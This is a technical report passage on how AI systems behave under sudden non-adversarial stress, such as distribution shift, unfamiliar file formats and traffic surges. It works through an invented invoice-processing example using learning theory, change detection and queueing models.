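# How AI systems behave under sudden, non-adversarial stress

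## What counts as sudden, non-adversarial stress

AI systems read documents, answer customers, steer vehicles and operate other software. Developers train and test them under one set of conditions, but those conditions sometimes change suddenly, such as when traffic jumps, a supplier switches file formats, an engineer edits a setting or a city loses power. Often nobody intends harm. The effects of such shocks on AI systems are a question for machine learning and for two older fields, fault-tolerant computing and safety engineering. Researchers in the three fields sometimes use different words for the same things.

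An invented example will help explain most of the terms. A wholesaler uses an AI system to read suppliers' invoices, check them against orders and queue them for payment. At nine one Monday, a supplier sends a backlog of invoices, and the system receives ten times its usual number of requests. At ten, another supplier changes its accounting software, and its invoices start arriving in a file type that was not in the system's training or testing. At eleven, an administrator connects a currency converter, and the system starts using it on the next foreign invoice.

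A sudden shift is a change in inputs, load or surroundings that happens in one step, leaving no time to retrain the model or adapt gradually. All three events qualify, and they are non-adversarial because nobody chose them to make the system fail. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and measures, distinguishes disruptions that deplete a resource from disruptions for which an agent has no established policy. The wholesaler faces both kinds in one morning. The surge uses up computing capacity. The strange file doesn't, but no one has decided what the system should do with it.

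Slow drift, unlike sudden stress, leaves time to respond. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines a drift's width w as the interval between its start and end, with w = 0 for a sudden drift and w > 0 for a gradual one. *When to Retrain* (2026) contrasts a fraud pattern that changes overnight with user preferences that shift over weeks. As preferences shift, a team can watch accuracy fall, collect new examples and retrain the model. When the fraud pattern changes overnight, the team has to rely on the model already in use and its existing safeguards.

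Whether a change is sudden depends on how fast people can respond to it, not just on its size. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), ChatGPT users' calls to outside tools through one common interface reached 98 times their January level by August 2026. That increase was much larger than the wholesaler's tenfold jump, but it took seven months, and operators could add servers along the way. A change that takes a week may be gradual for the people who run the hardware but sudden for the people who retrain the model.

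An attack differs from non-adversarial stress because an attacker searches for the weak point, and may try a thousand variants to find one that works. A failure rate over ordinary inputs is therefore a poor guide to how a system will handle attacks, but it is some guide to how the system will handle shocks that nobody selected. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats resilience to attack as a separate principle. The damage can look the same in both cases. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the source of much of the vocabulary below, compares an intrusion with a physical disturbance that gets in through missing shielding.

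Non-adversarial stress can come from deliberate choices as well as accidents. Avižienis and colleagues count deliberate bad decisions among the nonmalicious causes of trouble, for instance when an operator breaks a procedure without realising what damage may follow. Another example is an administrator who skips the test of a new currency converter to save an hour.

### Where a shock can land

The model, the trained network that turns inputs into outputs, is only one part of the wholesaler's system. Parsing code first turns each file into text or an image. The model reads the result and queries tools such as the order database. Serving hardware runs the model and needs power, cooling and a network. A configuration sets which version of the model runs, how long it waits for a reply and which tools it may use. A clerk handles the invoices that the rest of the system cannot settle.

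The surge strains the hardware, and soon afterwards the clerk, if timeouts send hundreds of invoices to someone who normally sees five. The new file type affects the parser, which may lose a column before the model receives anything. The converter changes both the tools and the configuration. None of these changes has to alter the model's weights. Given the same text and settings as on Sunday, the model would behave as it did then, so a test of the model alone would find nothing wrong, even while the system as a whole pays the wrong amounts or makes no payments.

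The same is true outside the invented case. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) list a similar set of parts for systems built on language models and add that failures often spread from one part to another. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) draws on eight weeks of incident reports from one such system in operation, where the longest-lasting failures were in the connections between simple parts that were each correct.

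### Shifts in the data

Sometimes the shock does reach the model, as an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those the system was trained or tested on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) sets out the standard kinds of shift. Here, x is an input, such as a scanned invoice, y is its correct label, such as "ordinary invoice" or "credit note", and p(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input.

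In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the probability of each label given an input, p(y|x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Pedestrians look different in the night images, but the correct label is still "pedestrian". The shift would not harm a model that had learned p(y|x) correctly for every possible x, but training teaches this reliably only for kinds of input with enough examples.

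In a label shift, the proportions of the labels, p(y), change, while the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x|y), stays the same. Suppose that credit notes make up 2% of the wholesaler's documents, and that a smudged page's appearance is ten times as likely for a credit note as for an invoice. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the page is a credit note are 10 × 0.02/0.98, a probability of about 17%. If credit notes jump to 30% at the end of the year, the probability for the same page rises to about 81%, so the best guess changes from invoice to credit note. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with a more drastic change, the arrival of a new class.

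In a concept shift p(x) stays put and p(y|x) changes. A tax authority alters a rule at midnight, and an invoice that belonged in one category on Sunday belongs in another on Monday. This is awkward for monitoring. A change in p(x) is in principle detectable without labels, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* notes, but here the inputs look exactly as they did, and only someone who knows the new correct answers can see the error. (The similar term "concept drift" is less tidy: *When to Retrain* reserves it for changes in p(y|x), while the *Framework* applies it to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels.)

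A shift in the data can start inside the system. One of Hodge and colleagues' examples of covariate shift is a software module that works in Celsius in a system that assumes Fahrenheit. The model then receives strange input because of a bug in another component.

Hodge and colleagues also distinguish what a model has learned from its operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the designers make their safety claims. A Chinese road sign lies outside the domain of a car built for Europe, so the designers never claimed that the car could handle it. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the model may still fail on it because the training images included too few examples of it. That failure would contradict the designers' claims.

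### Faults and failures

Avižienis and colleagues describe a chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is the underlying cause, such as a parser that assumes the tax is always in the fourth column. It can lie dormant for years. When the new file type arrives, the fault becomes active and produces an error, which is a wrong value somewhere inside the system. If a later check against the order catches the value, no failure occurs. If the wrong payment goes out, the error has reached the people who rely on the system, and the system has failed. A correct payment that goes out too late is also a failure, but of timing rather than content.

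On this account, an outside disturbance usually causes a failure only when the system already has a weakness. Asking whether the new file type or the old parser caused the wrong payment is therefore often pointless, because both were necessary.

*Resilience Design Patterns* (2016), written for very large computers, defines failure as a departure from the system's specification. Avižienis and colleagues define it as a departure from what the system is for, and accept that the specification itself may be wrong. Their broader definition suits sudden shifts better, because a specification is likely to omit events that nobody foresaw. If the wholesaler's specification never mentions the new file type, the system can meet the specification and still pay the wrong sum. Failure here therefore means behaviour that departs from what the system's users or callers need. Under this definition, as Avižienis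 and colleagues admit, deciding what counts as a failure is a matter of judgement.

An explicit failure produces an error message, a crash or a timeout, while a silent failure produces output that looks normal but is wrong. (Avižienis and colleagues call the latter an "unsignaled failure" and use "silent failure" to mean no output at all.) In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) show that a small change in how a filter value is written can cause a silent failure. They queried a commercial data service with filters for seniority and company size. With the size written as "51,200", the format the vendor uses, the service returned 28,417 results. With "51-200" it returned 160,884, the same number as with no size filter, so the filter evidently had no effect. With "vice_president" in place of "vp" it returned none. Every reply had HTTP status 200, which means success, and no error field.

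Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found that AI agents treated a tool's failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value.

Faults also differ in how long they last. *Fault Tolerant Real Time Systems* (2010) calls a fault permanent if it remains until someone repairs it, transient if it goes away by itself, and intermittent if it keeps switching between active and harmless. The parser's missing support for a file type is a permanent fault, and a dropped network connection is a transient one. If one server in eight still runs last week's configuration, roughly one invoice in eight goes wrong, and the fault looks intermittent from outside.

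Retrying a request is a good response to a transient fault but doesn't fix a permanent one. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that blind retries beat a more careful guard that withholds suspect results when faults clear within one or two calls. During a surge, however, retries add to the load and can cause a metastable failure, a degraded condition that continues after the shock that started it has gone.

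### Agents, tool calls and MCP

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions and reading their results. Syed and colleagues add to their definition that people check on an agent far less often than it acts. The infrequent checks are a problem under sudden stress because the wholesaler's agent may queue forty payments after the first wrong exchange rate before the clerk next looks at the screen.

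The agent acts through tool calls, each consisting of a structured request to outside software and the reply. Many agents now make these requests through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface to tools made by different parties. Anthropic introduced MCP as an open standard and later donated it to a fund under the Linux Foundation, when there were more than 10,000 active public MCP servers (Anthropic, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*). In their July 2026 release post, the maintainers put downloads of their main development kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

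The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification *Tools* (2026) uses a weather tool as its example. The request contains the tool's name and the argument "New York". The reply contains a line of text about the weather and a field, isError, set to false. If the tool cannot do what the agent asked, for example because a travel date is in the past, isError is true and the text explains why. A call to an unknown tool produces a separate kind of error message. These mechanisms report explicit failures. If a service ignores half a query and reports success, the MCP server in front of it has no error to pass on. A tool may also publish a schema for its output, which the receiving software can use to check the reply, but a wrong exchange rate would still pass if it is a number in the right field.

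The protocol also makes some sudden shifts routine. A server's list of tools may change over time, and the server is supposed to notify only clients that have subscribed to these changes. Two servers may each offer a tool called "search", and the specification leaves it to the client to tell them apart. The maintainers have adopted a rule that deprecated features of the protocol keep working for at least twelve months, which gives anyone who reads the deprecation notice time to adapt.

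### Stopping, falling back and degrading

A fallback is what a system switches to when its normal method is unavailable or doubtful, such as an older model, a fixed rule or a human clerk. A safe state is a condition, often a stop, in which the system does no further harm. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as a way to achieve this (European Commission, *Article 15*). The Act's preamble gives the example of a mechanism that lets a system safely interrupt its operation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 75*). Whether a stop counts as a safe state depends on the surroundings, since stopping is usually harmless when processing invoices but may not be for a car in the fast lane.

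Suppose next that the wholesaler screens every payment through an outside fraud-checking service, and the service goes down. A system that fails closed blocks all payments until the service returns, while one that fails open lets them all through unchecked. Security engineers tend to prefer failing closed, but the choice is harder if the blocked payments include wages or payments for medical supplies. Somebody should decide which to use before an outage happens.

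In graceful degradation, a system provides reduced but still useful and predictable service instead of stopping. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), which covers agents that act through a body such as a robot's, describes this as a curve M(λ), where λ is the severity of the stress, from 0 to 1, and M(λ) is the system's remaining margin. The stress capacity λ* is the largest λ at which the system still performs acceptably. Two systems with the same λ* can behave very differently beyond it, one slowing down and the other collapsing. Avižienis and colleagues add that a system in a degraded mode signals this to its users. A fallback that returns worse answers without marking them as worse comes close to being a silent failure.

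### Kinds of evidence

Each kind of evidence about such shocks has limits. Theoretical results can cover shocks that have not happened yet, but they hold only under their assumptions. A guarantee for covariate shift, for example, assumes that p(y|x) has not changed, which nobody can confirm from the inputs alone. Experimenters can isolate a cause, but they have to choose the shock. Kraishan picked four faults, let each fire only once and had later calls behave normally, so agents always had a chance to recover, which they would not have during an outage of several hours. Operating records cover real traffic, but companies publish only what they happen to count and are willing to share. The Agentic AI Foundation concedes that nobody can tell from its usage figures where calls fail. Case reports follow a single event most closely, but operators write most of them, using logs that outsiders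 cannot inspect and for readers who include customers and regulators. Even a candid operator can report only what someone noticed. In the system described in *When Errors Become Narratives*, the best detector of silent failures was a person reading the output, so failures that person missed may well be absent from the record.

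## What theory predicts about unfamiliar inputs and sudden load

Learning theory covers the wholesaler's strange file type, and queueing theory covers the surge in requests. Both have exact results, but these depend on quantities that are hard to measure before a shock.

### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a well-known limit on how badly a classifier can do on new data. It applies to classifiers that choose between two labels, such as "invoice" and "credit note". Let H be the family of classifiers from which training selects one, for example all networks of a certain design. For any classifier h in H,

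ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½d + λ

Here ε_old(h) is the error rate on data like the training data, and ε_new(h) is the error rate after the shift. Developers know ε_old(h) from ordinary testing.

The divergence d compares the old inputs with the new ones. Any two classifiers in H disagree at some rate on the old inputs and at some rate on the new ones. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates, over all pairs of classifiers in H. Differences that no classifier in H can detect therefore don't affect d. For example, if a supplier switches to blue paper but every classifier in H works from greyscale scans that come out the same, the switch adds nothing to d. Calculating d doesn't require any labels.

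The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error rates on the old and new data that any single classifier in H can achieve. (It is unrelated to the severity λ in the degradation curve M(λ).) It is large when no one rule works well for both kinds of data. Suppose a minus sign before the total has always meant a credit note, but the new supplier uses it for a discount, and nothing else on the page distinguishes the two. Any rule that is right for the old suppliers is then wrong for the new one, so λ is large.

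To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier whose error rates on the old and new data have the smallest sum, λ. On the new data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, their rate of disagreement on the new data is at most their rate on the old data plus ½d. On the old data, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The new error of h is therefore at most its old error plus ½d plus λ. If the old error is 2%, ½d is 6% and λ is 3%, the new error is at most 11%.

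Nobody can calculate λ without labels for the new data, because one of its two parts is an error rate on that data. The wholesaler could collect 10,000 of the new invoices and still not know what the minus sign means, because the files would look the same under either meaning.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves a general version of this point. Suppose some set A of inputs never occurs in the training data but does occur after the shift. Suppose also that two possible labelling rules give opposite answers on A and agree everywhere else. Both rules produce the same training data, so training gives the same model either way. For every input in A, that model is wrong under one rule or the other. If A makes up 20% of the new inputs, the model's error must be at least 10% under one of the two rules, whatever the training method.

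*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports that a small divergence does not guarantee success even under covariate shift, in which the probability of each label given the input stays the same, and that a learner's error can still exceed one half with high probability. λ must also be small, and it may not be, because the correct rule can stay the same yet be too complicated for any classifier in H to follow on both kinds of data.

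The bound is more useful after a failure. Since λ is the smallest possible sum of the two error rates, every classifier in H satisfies ε_old(h) + ε_new(h) ≥ λ. If λ is 30% and the old error was 2%, the new error is at least 28%. A large λ therefore means that a classifier that passed its old tests will do badly on the new data, whereas a large d means only that the bound no longer guarantees it will do well. On Monday morning, the bound can't guarantee the classifier's accuracy, but once someone has labelled enough of the new invoices, the wholesaler can estimate both terms and see whether the classifier lacked examples or the old rule no longer works.

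Even the divergence is hard to estimate quickly. When developers estimate d from m unlabelled inputs of each kind, the bound from Ben-David and colleagues includes a correction for chance, equal to 4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m). δ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong, and v is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family H can label in every possible way. For a simple linear classifier with nine input features, v is 10. At δ = 5%, the correction is about 1.6 with 1,000 inputs, which makes the bound useless because no error rate exceeds 1. With 100,000 inputs, the correction is still about 0.2.

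The largest gap is harder to calculate for neural networks, because searching all pairs of networks is infeasible and a partial search underestimates the gap. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, therefore chose four bounds that they could calculate and tested them on digit images and X-rays, under conditions that favoured the bounds. All four gave limits on the error rate above 100% until the researchers used part of the training data to set a better starting point for the calculation. Some of the bounds then became tight, but only under the assumptions that the researchers had built into the tasks.

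A different approach lets the learner reject unfamiliar inputs. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study algorithms that receive labelled training data and a batch of unlabelled new inputs. The algorithm either rejects the batch or accepts it and returns a classifier with a guaranteed error rate. It must almost always accept a batch from the training distribution, so it can't simply reject everything. One of their methods compares the batch's averages, variances and higher-order statistics with those of the training distribution, and rejects the batch if the differences are too large. They proved that such methods run efficiently for some simple classifiers, such as decision trees, when the training inputs follow a convenient distribution. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to broad classes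 of regression problems.

This is closer to what an operator needs, since rejection can activate a fallback. But the method needs a whole batch of new inputs, and when no single rule fits both kinds of data perfectly, the guaranteed error again includes a multiple of λ. Klivans and colleagues proved that no algorithm of this type can avoid that term.

### The limits of detecting unfamiliar inputs

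The wholesaler could also try to recognise the new file type as new and send those files to the clerk. *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that this is a separate task from handling them correctly. A detector that flags every file from a new supplier makes no payment errors on those files, but the clerk has to process all of them.

Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs use the classifier's raw scores for each label. A common one applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, and flags the input if the largest number is low. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so raw scores of 9 and 2 give the same top value, 0.999, as scores of −1 and −8, although the second pair may belong to a page that resembles neither label. The energy score, an alternative that the textbook describes, separates the two cases, with values of about −9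 and 1, where a higher value suggests an unfamiliar input. Someone still has to choose a threshold, ideally using representative examples, which don't exist for a shock that hasn't happened yet.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no detector can work for every kind of unfamiliar input. In their setting, a learner trains only on familiar inputs and must then sort a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. They call detection learnable if, as the training data grow, the learner's error approaches that of the best detector in its family, at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

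If all combinations are possible, detection is not learnable for any family that contains at least two different detectors. The cause is overlap, meaning that the same file could be familiar or unfamiliar. A detector can avoid all mistakes on familiar files by accepting everything, or on unfamiliar files by flagging everything, but with overlap it cannot avoid both kinds of mistake. The best compromise depends on the share of unfamiliar files, and the training data contain no information about that share. Suppose a supplier's new software writes amounts in cents instead of euros and changes nothing else. "1250" may be an old amount or a new one, and a detector cannot determine which from the file alone.

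Fang and colleagues showed that even without overlap, detection by standard fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that helps little in practice, since a one-megapixel scan in pure black and white has 2^1,000,000 possible versions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability by letting the amount of training data depend on the particular distributions, with no common limit. Detection without overlap was still unlearnable in general. Any finite sample of familiar inputs is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar.

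Their more encouraging results require extra assumptions. Detection becomes learnable under the relaxed definition if some minimum distance separates all familiar inputs from all unfamiliar ones, or if the probability density of either kind varies smoothly enough. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that standard benchmarks may have such properties, which would explain why detectors often do well on them. Fang and colleagues similarly expect success when the unfamiliar images differ clearly in both subject and style. A holiday photo in the invoice folder is an easy case, but an invoice with two columns swapped is much harder to detect and more likely to cause a wrong payment. A detector's score on a benchmark of easy cases is therefore weak evidence about swapped columns, and only tests with realistic files can show how well it detects them.

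### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector with good error rates can produce mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are unfamiliar. A detector that catches 95% of the unfamiliar requests and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones would raise 950 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
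|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Familiar | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| All requests | 50,900 | 949,100 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms, about 1.9%, are real. A clerk who spent one minute on each alarm would need almost 850 hours to check them all. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.1%, with the detector still catching 95% of the unfamiliar requests.

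This problem may not show up in published scores. Fang and colleagues note that researchers often report measures such as AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Because AUROC doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, it is convenient when nobody knows their share, but it can't be used to predict how many alarms will be false.

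If a sudden shift makes 30% of requests unfamiliar, the same detector flags 320,000 out of a million, and 285,000 of those alarms (89%) are real. The detector is therefore most informative during the shock, if operators haven't switched it off after months of false alarms. The overall alarm rate also rises from 5.1% to 32%, and a monitor can track that rate even when individual alarms are unreliable.

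### How quickly a monitor can notice a lasting change

Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. Observations follow one distribution until some unknown moment and a different one afterwards. The monitor should raise an alarm soon after the change but rarely before it.

A standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a running score S and updates it after each observation x_t:

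S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln(p₁(x_t)/p₀(x_t)))

Here p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of the observation before and after the change. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold. The logarithm is negative on average before the change, so S keeps falling back to zero, and positive on average afterward, so S climbs. As *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains, the average climb per observation is the Kullback-Leibler divergence D between the new distribution and the old one. D measures the average evidence of the change per observation, in units called nats when the logarithm is natural.

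Gary Lorden worked out in 1971 how fast such a monitor can be. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, he was the first to ask which procedure has the smallest worst-case delay among those with a given mean time between false alarms. He found that CUSUM comes close to the optimum. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln(γ)/D

where γ is the mean number of inputs between false alarms. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, gives the intuition: keeping false alarms that rare requires ln(γ) nats of evidence, and each input after the change supplies D nats on average.

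With one false alarm per million inputs, ln(γ) is about 13.8. At 0.05 nats per input, the delay is 13.8/0.05, or about 276 inputs. The detector in the table would provide roughly 0.05 nats per input if a shock raised the unfamiliar share from 0.1% to a little over 9% and the monitor used only the detector's flags. The delay would be under four seconds for a service with 80 requests a second, but most of a day for a company with 300 invoices a day, which might by then have paid many of them. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ, allowing only one false alarm per ten million inputs would add just 46 inputs to it.

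None of this helps with a single odd input. In the example, each flagged request adds 0.97 to the score and each unflagged one subtracts 0.09, so about eleven ordinary requests cancel out one flagged request. Starting from zero, even fourteen flagged requests in a row would leave the score just short of 13.8. If one strange invoice arrives among thousands of ordinary ones, the score rises slightly and drifts back to zero, probably after the payment has gone out. Catching a single case requires an observation that is strong evidence by itself. A rule that stops any file type not on an approved list can do this, because such a file would almost never appear under the old conditions. But the rule would not catch swapped columns in a familiar format.

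Lorden's formula also underestimates how long it takes to detect lasting changes in practice. CUSUM can reach the theoretical limit only if p₁ is known, but operators seldom know in advance what a shock will look like. Itkin applied the theory to language models, treating the first word fragment of a fabricated passage as the moment of change. The theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 fragments, but the best detectors took 11 to 13 when they caught the change, and they missed more than two thirds of changes. Much of the gap arose because the learned scores used less than a quarter of the information in the data.

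### How a queue responds to a spike

Queueing theory starts from a simple relation known as Little's law:

N = a × W

N is the average number of requests in the system, a is the average number of arrivals per second, and W is the average number of seconds a request spends in the system, including processing. If 80 requests arrive each second and each spends 0.05 seconds in the system, the system contains four requests on average. The law holds for long-run averages in any system that keeps up with arrivals, regardless of the order in which it processes requests.

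In the simplest queue, a single server handles one request at a time, requests arrive at random, and processing times vary randomly around an average of 1/c seconds, so the capacity is c requests a second. (The technical assumption is that both the times between arrivals and the processing times follow exponential distributions.) A new request finds N others in the system on average, and the server must finish those before it finishes the new one. Therefore W = (N + 1)/c. Replacing N with a × W and solving for W gives

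W = 1/(c − a)

This waiting time, which again includes the processing, depends on spare capacity. With a capacity of 100 requests a second, it grows as follows.

| Arrivals per second | Average time in system | Average number in system |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 s | 4 |
| 90 | 0.1 s | 9 |
| 95 | 0.2 s | 19 |
| 99 | 1 s | 99 |

Raising arrivals from 80 to 90 adds a twentieth of a second to the delay. Raising them from 90 to 99 adds almost a second, and at 100 the formula has no finite answer. Real model servers process many requests together, and long documents take more work than short ones, so the exact figures will differ, but the steep rise near capacity is a general feature of queues with random arrivals.

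When arrivals exceed capacity, the averages no longer apply, but simple arithmetic gives the backlog. If arrivals jump from 80 to 120 a second for five minutes, a server that handles 100 a second falls behind by 20 requests every second and ends the spike with 6,000 waiting. A request that arrives at that point waits about 60 seconds. When arrivals return to 80 a second, the server has spare capacity for 20 requests a second and clears the backlog in another five minutes.

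*Inside the Trap* (Valse and Jannesari, 2026) gives the classical rule. A backlog clears only if arrivals are below capacity, and the time to clear it equals the work in the backlog divided by one minus the load, where the load is arrivals as a fraction of capacity. In the example, that is 60 seconds of work divided by 0.2, or 300 seconds. If the service normally ran at 95 requests a second, the same backlog would take 20 minutes to clear. A company that trims its spare capacity to save money therefore recovers from backlogs more slowly, though it may notice little difference on an ordinary day.

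### When retries keep the queue full

So far, every sender has waited for a reply, but most software gives up after a fixed time and tries again. Suppose that senders time out after 30 seconds and send each request up to three times in total, and that the server processes every copy because it can't detect when a sender has given up.

Halfway through the five-minute spike, the backlog reaches 3,000 requests and the wait reaches 30 seconds. Later requests time out, and their senders retry them. After the spike ends, users make only 80 new requests a second, but each one reaches the server three times, so the offered load (all arrivals, including retries) is 240 a second. The server can process 100 a second, so the queue grows by 140 a second and never clears. The server runs at full capacity, but its useful output is zero because it finishes each copy only after the sender has stopped waiting.

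The outcome depends on how long the spike lasts, with a tipping point somewhere between two and three minutes. A two-minute spike would leave 2,400 requests waiting, a delay of 24 seconds. No requests would time out, and the queue would clear in another two minutes. After a three-minute spike, retries would already be arriving faster than the server could absorb them.

For the server to recover, demand also has to fall well below its normal level. Before the spike, the server easily handled 80 new requests a second. Afterwards, with three copies of each request arriving, the queue starts to shrink only when demand falls below about 33 new requests a second. Three copies per request is the worst case for senders that try three times, but at the normal load of 80, an average of 1.25 copies would be enough to use up all the spare capacity.

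### Metastable failure

Bronson and colleagues (2021) and Lexiang Huang and colleagues (2022) gave this pattern its standard description. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (Huang and Liu, 2026) summarises it as a trigger that starts the trouble and a sustaining effect that prevents recovery after the trigger ends. In the example, the spike is the trigger and the retries are the sustaining effect. The system recovers when something breaks the loop, such as senders stopping their retries, or an operator emptying the queue and blocking most new requests for a while.

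Metastable failure differs from ordinary overload because the server can be in either of two very different states at the same level of demand. At 80 new requests a second, it can have four requests in the system or many thousands, depending on what happened earlier, so current demand alone isn't enough to tell which state it is in. Adding servers may not help much unless there are enough to handle the retries as well.

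Servers for AI agents can have a sustaining effect that needs no retries. At each step, an agent resends the whole conversation to the model. The server keeps its earlier results in memory, in a prefix cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again. In Valse and Jannesari's workload, the server processed 551 tokens (the word fragments that language models handle) in a typical step if the earlier results were still in memory, and about 11,100 if they were not.

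Suppose a burst slows the server. Each agent's session lasts longer, so by Little's law more sessions are open at once. Their combined conversations no longer fit in memory, and the server discards results that it will soon need again. Each step then takes far more work, which slows the server further. Both teams produced this collapse on real model servers by adding bursts of extra sessions. Here too, arrivals must fall well below normal capacity before the server recovers. Huang and Liu estimated that their server could handle about 0.05 new sessions a second while its cache worked, but that without the cache it could clear a backlog only if arrivals fell below about 0.013 a second.

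Valse and Jannesari also proved that, as the backlog grows, an idealised server of this kind spends more of its time on the early steps of sessions, when conversations are still short and need less processing. In their workload, it therefore completed more sessions per second than it could sustain with a normal mix of steps. An operator might mistake this completion rate for the server's true capacity, cut arrivals to just below it, and find that the backlog keeps growing. They don't claim to have proved that real servers converge to the idealised one.

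A remedy has to address the sustaining effect. Turning off retries would not help a server whose cache has collapsed. Limiting the number of open sessions could restore the cache, because the remaining conversations would fit in memory again while the other sessions wait.

### Thresholds that normal running hides

Unfamiliar inputs and sudden load can both push a system past a threshold that isn't visible in normal operation. At 80 requests a second, the queue in the example looks the same whether senders time out after 30 seconds or after 10. But with the shorter timeout, requests would begin to time out 50 seconds into the spike instead of 150. Similarly, two classifiers may each have a 2% error rate on the usual invoices, even though one finds the tax by its column heading and the other by its position on the page. The difference appears only when a supplier moves the column.

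Operators therefore can't find these thresholds by watching a healthy system more closely. They can calculate some of them if they know the capacity, the timeouts and the number of retries, but the retry settings are often in other companies' software. For unfamiliar inputs, the three important quantities are λ, the distance between familiar and unfamiliar files, and the information that each input gives a monitor. All three depend on the shock, so somebody has to measure them, either by causing a chosen shock or by studying one that has already happened.

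The two kinds of stress can also combine, but each result above varies only one of them. Suppose the server normally needs 10 milliseconds per request, and 3% of requests suddenly arrive in a new file type that takes 100 milliseconds. The average rises to 12.7 milliseconds, and capacity falls from 100 requests a second to about 79. If 80 requests arrive each second, the queue starts to grow even though traffic hasn't increased.

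## Tests with unfamiliar files, formats and inputs

Researchers can test how a system handles unfamiliar inputs by altering ordinary ones and counting its mistakes. The best-known early tests used images. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and fog, to a standard set of photographs at five levels of severity. In 2021, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published WILDS, a collection of real-world differences between training and test data, including tissue slides from hospitals that had supplied no training images. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, argued that the accuracy of neural networks falls gradually as inputs become less familiar, rather than suddenly at some boundary. Much of this work scored classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. The models that now read business documents generate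 text, so they can also produce a plausible total that appears nowhere on the page. Newer tests therefore use whole documents, and some researchers generate new pages to reduce the risk that models saw them in training.

### A scanned invoice with a blank text layer

Suppose one of the wholesaler's suppliers stops sending PDFs from its accounting software and starts scanning paper invoices. The software's PDFs include the characters on the page as a text layer, which other programs can extract. A scanner stores only a picture of the page, so the text layer is blank unless someone runs optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of letters into text.

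The system first identifies the file type, usually from the file's extension or opening bytes. If the supplier sent a type the system doesn't accept, the system would fail explicitly by rejecting it with an error message, and the clerk could ask for another copy. But the scan passes because it has the same extension and opening bytes as the old invoices. Identification can also fail silently by getting a detail of the format wrong. If a text file separates its columns with semicolons and writes amounts as "1250,00", a program that expects commas between columns will split the amount in two.

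Next, the system converts the file into something the model can process. The text extractor finds no characters and returns an empty result without reporting an error, because an empty text layer is valid. A simple check for empty text would turn this into an explicit failure, but it wouldn't catch a file that is only partly blank, such as a scanned invoice behind a digital cover letter. Such gaps are common. In *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks*, Lin, Low and colleagues (2026) collected 150 clinical trial protocols from 106 sponsors. In up to 31.5% of the files, depending on the task, necessary content was missing from the text layer or garbled in it.

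Conversion can also scramble characters, substitute words or drop pages. *AdaParse* (2025) lists all three failures and reports that the otherwise most accurate parser was the one that dropped whole pages. Some failures are visible, as in *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026), where vertical watermarks in two security reports broke up into one-character lines and the system failed to index either report until the developers added a cleaning step.

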